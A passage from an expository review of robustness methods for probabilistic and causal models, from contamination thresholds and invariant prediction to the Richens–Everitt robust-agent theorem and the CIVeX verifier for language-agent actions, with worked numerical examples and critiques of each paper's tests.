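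One possible reason is that Δ equals the frequency of the observed features multiplied by the margin between the two classes, which is 0.09 × 0.8 for the sensors. A prediction about a combination that occurs once in 10,000 cases therefore has a threshold of at most 0.0001, even if the class is certain. Distrusting rare combinations makes sense when training data are scarce or unrepresentative, but otherwise it may put clear-cut predictions at the bottom of the list.

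The two approaches can be combined by taking a weighted average of a prediction's rank under each, with the weight learned from the training data. According to the abstract, this hybrid "outperforms both". With entropy and the whole-distribution threshold, the hybrid was best or tied for best on nine of the 14 data sets, but on a health survey it did worse than either approach alone.

In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, a later comparison that also covers generative forests, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) report that robustness can outperform uncertainty measures on real data, with and without distribution shift. Their newest experiments, from September 2026, use 11 data sets and add thresholds for two other kinds of neighbourhood, but do not test distribution shift. One kind limits the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences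 between two distributions' probabilities. The other limits the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the original probability.

| Measure | Average score, naive Bayes | Average score, generative forest |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination threshold | 0.881 | 0.878 |
| Total variation threshold | 0.877 | 0.880 |
| Chi-squared threshold | 0.884 | 0.880 |
| Best uncertainty measure with retraining | 0.882 | 0.877 |
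| Best uncertainty measure without retraining | 0.879 | 0.842 |

For naive Bayes the differences are too small to matter, and Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best measure. The differences are larger for the forests. Among the tenth of predictions in which a forest was most confident, only about 81% were right, a lower share than when nearly all predictions were kept. Among the tenth with the highest thresholds, about 90% were right. Forests may be overconfident because a leaf fitted to a handful of cases can give one class a probability of 1. The thresholds avoid most of this problem without requiring retraining.

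Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, extend the method to any classifier that outputs class probabilities. Contaminating the whole distribution is useless with continuous features, because any exact combination of values has probability zero, which makes the threshold zero too. They therefore treat two distributions as close if the odds between any two events are similar under both. The robustness of a prediction is 1 − p₂/p₁, where p₁ is the probability of the most likely class and p₂ that of the second most likely. For the sensors this is 1 − 0.1/0.9, or about 0.89.

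With two classes, this number increases with p₁, so it ranks predictions in the same order as the classifier's confidence. It can add information only with three or more classes. Lassance and De Bock warn that it may favour overconfident predictions and recommend calibrating the classifier first.

A prediction that survives a change may still be wrong. The threshold guarantees only that the best prediction is the same under the true distribution and the learned one if the two are close enough. For example, with untouched sensors, "no fault" is the best prediction when A alarms and B is silent, but one in ten such machines is faulty.

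### How much of a disturbance reaches the next variable

A threshold indicates when a verdict flips, but not how far a change in one variable can shift the probabilities of others. For that, Leonelli, Smith and Wright (2024), in *The diameter of a stochastic matrix*, define the diameter of a probability table as the largest total variation distance between any two of its rows. Sensor B's table has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so its diameter is

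½ × (|0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9|) = 0.8.

A diameter of 0 means that the variable does not depend on its parents. If the variable always copies the value of one parent, the diameter is 1.

Their theorem concerns a variable Y whose table given X stays the same while the distribution of X changes. If the distribution of X moves by a total variation distance d, the distribution of Y moves by at most d times the diameter of Y's table, which is the largest distance between any two of its rows. This is because the old and new distributions of X agree on a share 1 − d of the probability, which contributes equally to the old and new distributions of Y. The remaining share d can fall on different rows, but no two mixtures of rows are further apart than the two most different rows. For example, if the fault rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3, d is 0.2. B's table has diameter 0.8, so the bound is 0.16, which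 is exactly how much B's alarm rate rises, from 0.18 to 0.34.

The diameters multiply along a chain. Suppose B sends its reading through a series of relays, each of which copies its input correctly 90% of the time. Each relay also has a diameter of 0.8, so the shift of 0.2 in the fault rate becomes 0.16 at B, 0.128 at the first relay and 0.102 at the second. After ten links, counting B as the first, about 11% of the original shift is left.

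In the chest-complaint network from the discussion of missing readings, smoking affects the X-ray through lung cancer and a node for "cancer or tuberculosis". The three tables along this path have diameters 0.09, 1 and 0.93, whose product is 0.084. Even if the network's figure for the share of smokers were completely wrong, its probability of an abnormal X-ray would be off by at most 8.4 percentage points. In a network learned from a survey of Italian firms, the table for revenue growth has a diameter of 0.167. If this table is right, errors in the variables that feed into it could change the predicted share of growing firms by at most 16.7 percentage points.

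This gives a quick upper bound on how much an intervention can change downstream variables, since even total control of X moves its distribution by at most 1. If the effects can travel by several routes, Leonelli and colleagues arrange overlapping groups of variables in a tree and multiply the diameters of the tables that link the groups. They also suggest asking experts for the most extreme rows of a table first, to find out which tables need careful work.

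The bound covers marginal probabilities only. Conditioning divides by the probability of the evidence, which can turn a small error into a large one.

### Changing one number at a time

Traditional sensitivity analysis handles conditional queries but usually varies a single table entry. If that entry is x, and the rest of its row adjusts so that the row still sums to one, the answer to a query has the form (ax + b) / (cx + d), where a, b, c and d are constants. In an example from *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011; first published in 2002), lowering one entry from 0.01 to 0.003 raises the answer from 0.25 to 0.5. Chan and Darwiche also describe a case in which an infinitesimal change in an entry changes the answer by 0.5.

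They show that the relative change in the entry's odds nevertheless limits the relative change in the query's odds. Computing this bound requires no inference in the network. In the first example, the entry's odds fall by a factor of 3.4 and the query's odds rise by a factor of 3. Leonelli and colleagues object that ratio-based measures depend heavily on accurate small probabilities, even though errors in these often make little difference to a decision. The objection is fair for marginal queries, but after rare evidence the small probabilities may determine the answer.

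Varying one entry at a time can also make a verdict look safer than it is. If x is the probability that B is silent during a fault, with everything else fixed, the probability of a fault given the two readings is x / (x + 0.9). The verdict flips only when x reaches 0.9, which takes a contamination of 8/9 in that row. Changing only the other row also takes 8/9. But one tamperer can change both rows, and then 4/9 in each is enough. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012; first published in 2004) gives a method for finding the smallest change to a whole table that would push a query past a chosen limit. For B, flipping the verdict by changing one row means multiplying or dividing its odds of silence by 81, while changing both rows takes only a factor of nine in each.

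## Predictors and agents that must do well under every intervention

The methods so far assess a rule already chosen. With a few candidate rules, one can compute the worst case for each and pick the rule whose worst case is lowest. But if the computed values are only outer bounds, this may select the rule with the tightest bound rather than the one with the lowest true worst case. Listing every rule is also impossible even for modest problems, since there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible rules for making a yes-or-no prediction from 16 yes-or-no features. It therefore helps to know in advance what kind of rule withstands interventions.

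### Predicting from causes and from effects

Suppose X causes Y and Y causes Z, and each step adds independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. We want to predict Y from X and Z. Using X as the prediction gives a mean squared error of 1. Using the average of X and Z reduces the error to 0.5, because the two noise terms partly cancel.

If an intervention shifts Z by s, the average shifts by s/2 and its error becomes 0.5 + s²/4, which exceeds 1 once s is larger than about 1.4. The prediction from X alone still has an error of 1 under any intervention on Z. Shifting X doesn't increase either predictor's error, because Y shifts with X.

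Predicting Y from its causes is safe only if no intervention changes how they produce Y. A shift in that mechanism reverses the ranking. If an intervention adds t to Y, the prediction from X has an error of 1 + t², while the average has an error of 0.5 + t²/4. For t = 2, these errors are 5 and 1.5.

### Invariant sets

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) call a set of features invariant if the distribution of Y given those features is the same in every environment. They prove that regressing Y on an invariant set gives the lowest worst-case squared error over all environments in which the invariance holds. The argument resembles the one for ignoring a suspect sensor, since in some of these environments the other features add no information about Y.

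The direct causes of Y form an invariant set if nobody intervenes on Y itself, but another invariant set may predict Y better. In the two-sensor network the fault has no causes, so a predictor built on direct causes would use neither sensor and always output a 10% chance of a fault. If only B is open to tampering, A's reading is also an invariant set and is far more useful. The best features to keep therefore depend on which variables the unknown process can change.

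A rule whose features are the causes of the outcome can be optimal under every intervention on those features. In the toy insurer, age and car type are the direct causes of cost. If missing an expensive customer is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to predict "high" for young drivers of sports cars and "low" for everyone else, as the insurer already does. If customers switch cars, this rule's expected loss can rise from 0.355 to 0.55, but no other rule would do better, because the best prediction for each group depends only on that group's own cost probability. The classifier in the larger insurance network lacked this protection because it relied on driving history, which is not a cause of medical cost.

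Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also give a method for finding an invariant set from data collected in several environments. The method regresses Y on every subset of features and tests whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in all environments. Of the subsets that pass, it keeps the one that predicts best on held-out data. Suppose someone shifted Z by 3 in one training environment. With enough data, every subset containing Z fails the test, and the method selects X. If nobody shifted Z during training, every subset passes and the method uses both variables, so a later shift of Z will make its predictions worse. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data cannot test whether the invariance will hold in a new environment, and they doubt that anyone can prove much about new environments without an assumption of this kind.

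Invariance can help even without an adversary. In one model, the strength and direction of Y's influence on Z vary randomly between environments, averaging zero. A regression on data pooled from a few training environments fits whatever relation those environments happened to have. Its average error over new environments is at least as high as the invariant predictor's. If the influence has a consistent direction, however, the pooled regression can have lower error until the variation between environments becomes large enough.

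### When the interventions are bounded

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) point out in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that regression on the direct causes protects against arbitrary interventions on the features but is not always worst-case optimal. For linear models with bounded interventions, other predictors do better in the worst case.

The example with X, Y and Z shows why. Suppose that nobody can shift Z by more than S in either direction. A predictor that gives weight w to Z and 1 − w to X has a worst-case error of

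(1 − w)² + w²(1 + S²),

which is smallest at w = 1/(2 + S²).

| Largest shift of Z | X alone | Average of X and Z | Best weight on Z | Worst-case error with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1/6 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.75 | 1/11 | 0.91 |
| no limit | 1 | no limit | 0 | 1 |

If the shift has any finite limit, a predictor does better by giving Z some weight. Ignoring Z entirely is optimal only when the adversary can shift it without limit.

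Anchor regression is a method for getting such intermediate predictors from data. It needs an observed variable, the anchor, that disturbs the system from outside while the data are being collected. Part of each prediction error is predictable from the anchor, and the rest is not. The method minimises

mean square of the rest + γ × mean square of the predictable part,

where the user chooses γ.

If the anchor shifts Z by +1 or −1 with equal probability, the predictable part has mean square w² and the rest has mean square (1 − w)² + w². Adding γ times the first to the second gives (1 − w)² + w²(1 + γ), which is the worst-case error above with S² = γ. Setting γ = 0 gives the average of X and Z, γ = 1 gives ordinary regression on the training data, and a very large γ gives X alone. With γ = 9, the predictor is optimal against shifts up to three times as large as those in the training data. This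 protection covers only variables that the anchor disturbed, so if the anchor never moved Z, no choice of γ reduces the weight on Z. Choosing γ is a judgment about how strong future interventions can be, much like choosing the width of a credal set.

### What an agent that adapts well must know

Unlike an invariant predictor, which uses the same prediction rule whatever has changed, an agent that knows what has changed can adjust to it. Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what such an agent must have learned about its environment in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

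Their agent observes some variables and makes one decision. Its payoff, or utility, depends on the decision and the state of the world. Its regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own policy. The interventions are "local", meaning that each replaces a variable's value with a fixed function of that value. For example, an intervention can set the value to a constant, add a constant to it, or swap yes and no, as when sensor B is inverted. Making B follow A is not a local intervention. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, in which each of several local interventions occurs with a stated probability.

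They prove that, for almost all environments, if an agent's policies are optimal under every mixture of local interventions, one can reconstruct from them the causal graph and the probability tables of all the variables that influence its utility. If the agent's regret is at most δ, one can reconstruct an approximation. For small δ, the errors in the tables grow in proportion to δ, and some weak arrows may be missing. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose policies with low regret.

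An invented example shows how the reconstruction works. A machine may leak coolant and may overheat. An agent that can observe neither must decide whether to run the machine or shut it down. Shutting it down is worth 0, running it without overheating 1, and running it with overheating −4. An onlooker knows these payoffs and can watch the agent's choices, but does not know how leaks and overheating are related.

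Present the agent with a mixture. With probability q somebody causes a leak, and otherwise somebody prevents the machine from overheating. The agent knows q but not which of the two has happened. If p is the probability of overheating after a leak, running the machine is worth

q(1 − 5p) + (1 − q) = 1 − 5pq.

An optimal agent runs the machine when q is below 1/(5p) and shuts it down when q is above that. If the onlooker sees the agent switch at q = 1/3, then p must be 0.6.

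The onlooker then repeats the experiment with "prevents a leak" in place of "causes a leak". If the agent switches at q = 0.8, the probability of overheating without a leak is 0.25. Since forcing the leak variable changes the probability of overheating, leaks influence overheating. Finally, the onlooker repeats the experiment with the leak variable left alone. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, the machine overheats 32% of the time, so it must leak 20% of the time. The onlooker has now recovered the whole causal network by recording only when the agent shuts the machine down.

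The general proof applies this idea to one variable at a time, holding the others fixed. It starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works back through their causes. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.30 and q = 0.37 in the first experiment, which puts the estimate of p between 0.55 and 0.67, still clearly above 0.25. If leaks had raised the probability of overheating only from 0.25 to 0.28, the agent could have switched at the same point in both experiments, and the onlooker would have missed the arrow.

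### Assumptions and objections

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision affects its utility only directly, not through other variables. Classification satisfies this, but most control problems do not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to those problems, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorem also assumes that no single decision is best in every state of the world, because an agent could then do well while knowing nothing. The "almost all" excludes finely tuned environments, such as one in which a variable changes the variance of the utility but never its average.

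The most demanding assumption is that the agent does well under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe. Richens and Everitt acknowledge this and expect that agents robust to fewer changes will reveal less of the causal network.

They tested the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables. When the agent's permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between its two decisions, the method found the correct direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents were simulations that started from the optimal policy and chose at random whenever the regret limit allowed it. The experiment therefore tests the method for extracting a model, but provides no evidence on whether trained systems are robust enough to have one.

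Saying that the agent "learned a causal model" also overstates the result. Richens and Everitt prove that the policies contain the same information as a causal model. A huge lookup table listing the best decision for every intervention would satisfy the theorem, even though it contains nothing like a graph and the agent does no causal reasoning. The proof for imperfect agents also appears to require low regret in each situation the agent can observe. An agent with low average regret could still do badly in rare situations.

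If two causal graphs fit the training data equally well but require different decisions, no learning method can guarantee low regret in both, however the agent stores its knowledge. For instance, the two graphs for Yugoslavia fitted the same data, but one gave a 22% chance of an attack after the forger's leaflets and the other gave 41%. If a general should mobilise when the probability exceeds 30%, an agent trained only on past records cannot determine what to advise, even if somebody tells it about the forger.

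### Known and unknown interventions

In the theorem, the agent knows which intervention, or which mixture of interventions, is in force. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and has to work out its consequences. Tampering is harder because the agent isn't told what the saboteur has done.

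Richens and Everitt argue that the theorem holds whether or not the agent knows the intervention. An agent that meets the regret limit without knowing the intervention would also meet it with that knowledge, since it could ignore what it knew. The argument is correct, but often no agent can meet the limit without knowing the intervention. Suppose that someone may either force the machine to overheat or prevent it from overheating, and the agent can't tell which. Running the machine has a regret of 4 in the first case, and shutting it down has a regret of 1 in the second. If the agent runs the machine with probability r, its regret is 4r in the first case and 1 − r in the second. The larger of the two is smallest at r = 0.2, where both are 0.8. No policy can guarantee a lower regret, so a theorem about agents with regret below 0.8 applies to no agent in this example.

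Agents that aim for the best guaranteed payoff do not need to know much about causes either. Here such an agent always shuts the machine down, which guarantees a payoff of 0 whether or not leaks cause overheating, so it does not even need to know that leaks exist. A temperature reading that nobody can tamper with would change this, because the agent could then respond to what had happened.

So the theorem does not cover a single policy that must cope with unknown interventions. To choose such a policy, one has to specify the possible interventions and compare policies by their worst cases, as Lally and colleagues do for sepsis treatment.

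### Checking a language agent's actions before it takes them

Comparing worst cases is also a way to decide whether to act at all. Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, applies this to language agents, which are language models that can use software tools to do things such as changing a database or restarting a service. An action may look beneficial in the logs only because people tended to take it when things were going well anyway. CIVeX is a program that checks each proposed action against one or more candidate causal graphs and returns one of four verdicts:

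1. If every candidate graph allows the action's effect to be estimated from the logs, CIVeX computes a 95% lower confidence bound on the benefit under each graph. It returns "execute" if the smallest of these bounds is at least zero and the action's cost is within a set limit.
2. If the smallest bound is negative or the cost is too high, it returns "reject".
3. If a graph contains a hidden common cause that prevents estimation, it returns "experiment", provided that the action is cheap and reversible.
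4. Otherwise, it returns "abstain".

In one of Rovai's examples, an agent proposes to add an index to a database table to make queries faster. The graph has two common causes, the number of queries and the number of writes, and the logs record both. After adjusting for them, CIVeX estimates that the index saves 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85, so the agent may go ahead. If the graph also had a hidden common cause, the agent would have to run an experiment first because, as in the drug study, it could not tell from the logs alone whether the index helps.

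Rovai proves that CIVeX has at most a 5% chance of approving a harmful action. The proof assumes that the true graph is among the candidates, that one case does not affect another, that the logs contain cases with and without the action in all relevant circumstances, and that the confidence bounds are valid. Adding candidate graphs does not weaken the guarantee, because CIVeX approves an action only if the bound from every graph is non-negative. A harmful action can therefore be approved only if the bound from the true graph is wrong.

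The abstract describes the 5% as a "per-execute" limit, but the proposition limits the probability that an action is both harmful and approved. If every action an agent proposed were harmful, CIVeX could approve one in twenty and still meet this limit, even though every approved action would be harmful.

### What the tests of CIVeX show

Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated decisions about databases, caches, logs and similar systems. About half of the proposed actions were harmful. In the "adversarial" cases, a strong hidden common cause made harmful actions look useful and vice versa. Correct refusals also raise the utility score, so refusing everything earns a positive score.

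| Method | Harmful and executed, adversarial | Useful and executed, adversarial | Utility, moderate confounding | Utility, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of effects | 0% | 54.5% | 2.90 | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 39.4% | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0% | 0% | 2.04 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning step by step | 0% | 20.0% | 2.28 | 1.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning step by step | 1.0% | 28.0% | 2.08 | 1.82 |
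| Approve what looks good in the logs | 28.3% | 6.9% | 2.90 | −0.27 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 0% | 1.43 | 0.99 |

CIVeX approved no harmful action in either setting. But when confounding was moderate, trusting the logs did as well as perfect knowledge, and CIVeX's caution lost about a fifth of the available utility. In the adversarial cases, its whole advantage over refusing every action came from the experiments. These were ideal because the simulation supplied data from a randomised trial whenever CIVeX requested one. A real agent would have to spend resources on each trial and might do harm while running it.

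The tests leave the main assumption largely unexamined. Rovai used a single candidate graph each time, so the rule that a benefit must hold under every graph was never tested. One test did use wrong graphs, but its errors were on the safe side because it marked recorded common causes as hidden. CIVeX then became more cautious, and the share of actions that it correctly approved fell from 32.4% to 17.9%. Leaving out a hidden common cause that exists is the dangerous mistake, because CIVeX would then treat a biased estimate as sound. In the adversarial cases, the bias is large enough to reverse the sign of the effect.

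Seeing no harmful approvals in 1,890 decisions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.16% if the decisions are independent. But they came from seven random batches, and Rovai recommends a far weaker limit when generalising to new batches, which is that the chance of a batch containing a harmful approval could be as high as 43%.

Two further tests used less artificial data. On records from an infant health programme with simulated outcomes, CIVeX approved 10 harmful treatments among 7,470 cases, while treating everyone would have harmed 487. The other test used logs from an online shop and counted an item as safe to recommend if its click rate was above average. Rovai reports no false approvals and 56.2% correct decisions, compared with 50% false approvals for a method that relies on the logs. But the published percentages imply that 56.2% of the items were below average, so rejecting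 every item would give the same score. CIVeX apparently approved nothing, which avoids false approvals but doesn't show that it can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

### Robots that use one fitted model

Other systems choose actions using causal calculations on a single model rather than a set of possible models. *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz, 2026) fits one probabilistic circuit to 1,742 successful runs of a robot moving a milk carton from a counter to a table. The robot proposes the parameters of a plan, such as where to stand and which arm to use, and a separate program tests the plan. If it fails, the system uses the circuit to identify the least plausible parameter and recommend a range of better values for the next attempt.

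In simulation, this reduced the number of failed attempts by 10.3% when the fitted model was good and by 37% when the researchers had deliberately made it worse. With the good model, the robot completed the task every time even without the causal diagnosis, so the diagnosis only made it more efficient.

The circuit can compute the exact effect of setting a parameter, but only in the model it has learned. If somebody narrows the passage between the counter and the table, the circuit will keep recommending positions that suited the old layout. It can detect a plan wholly outside its training data, but not a familiar plan that has stopped working. Vasantakumaar and colleagues can accept this because the separate test decides whether a plan is safe, so after a wrong recommendation the robot just has to try again. CIVeX has no such test, so an agent that acts on a wrong verdict has already changed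 the database.
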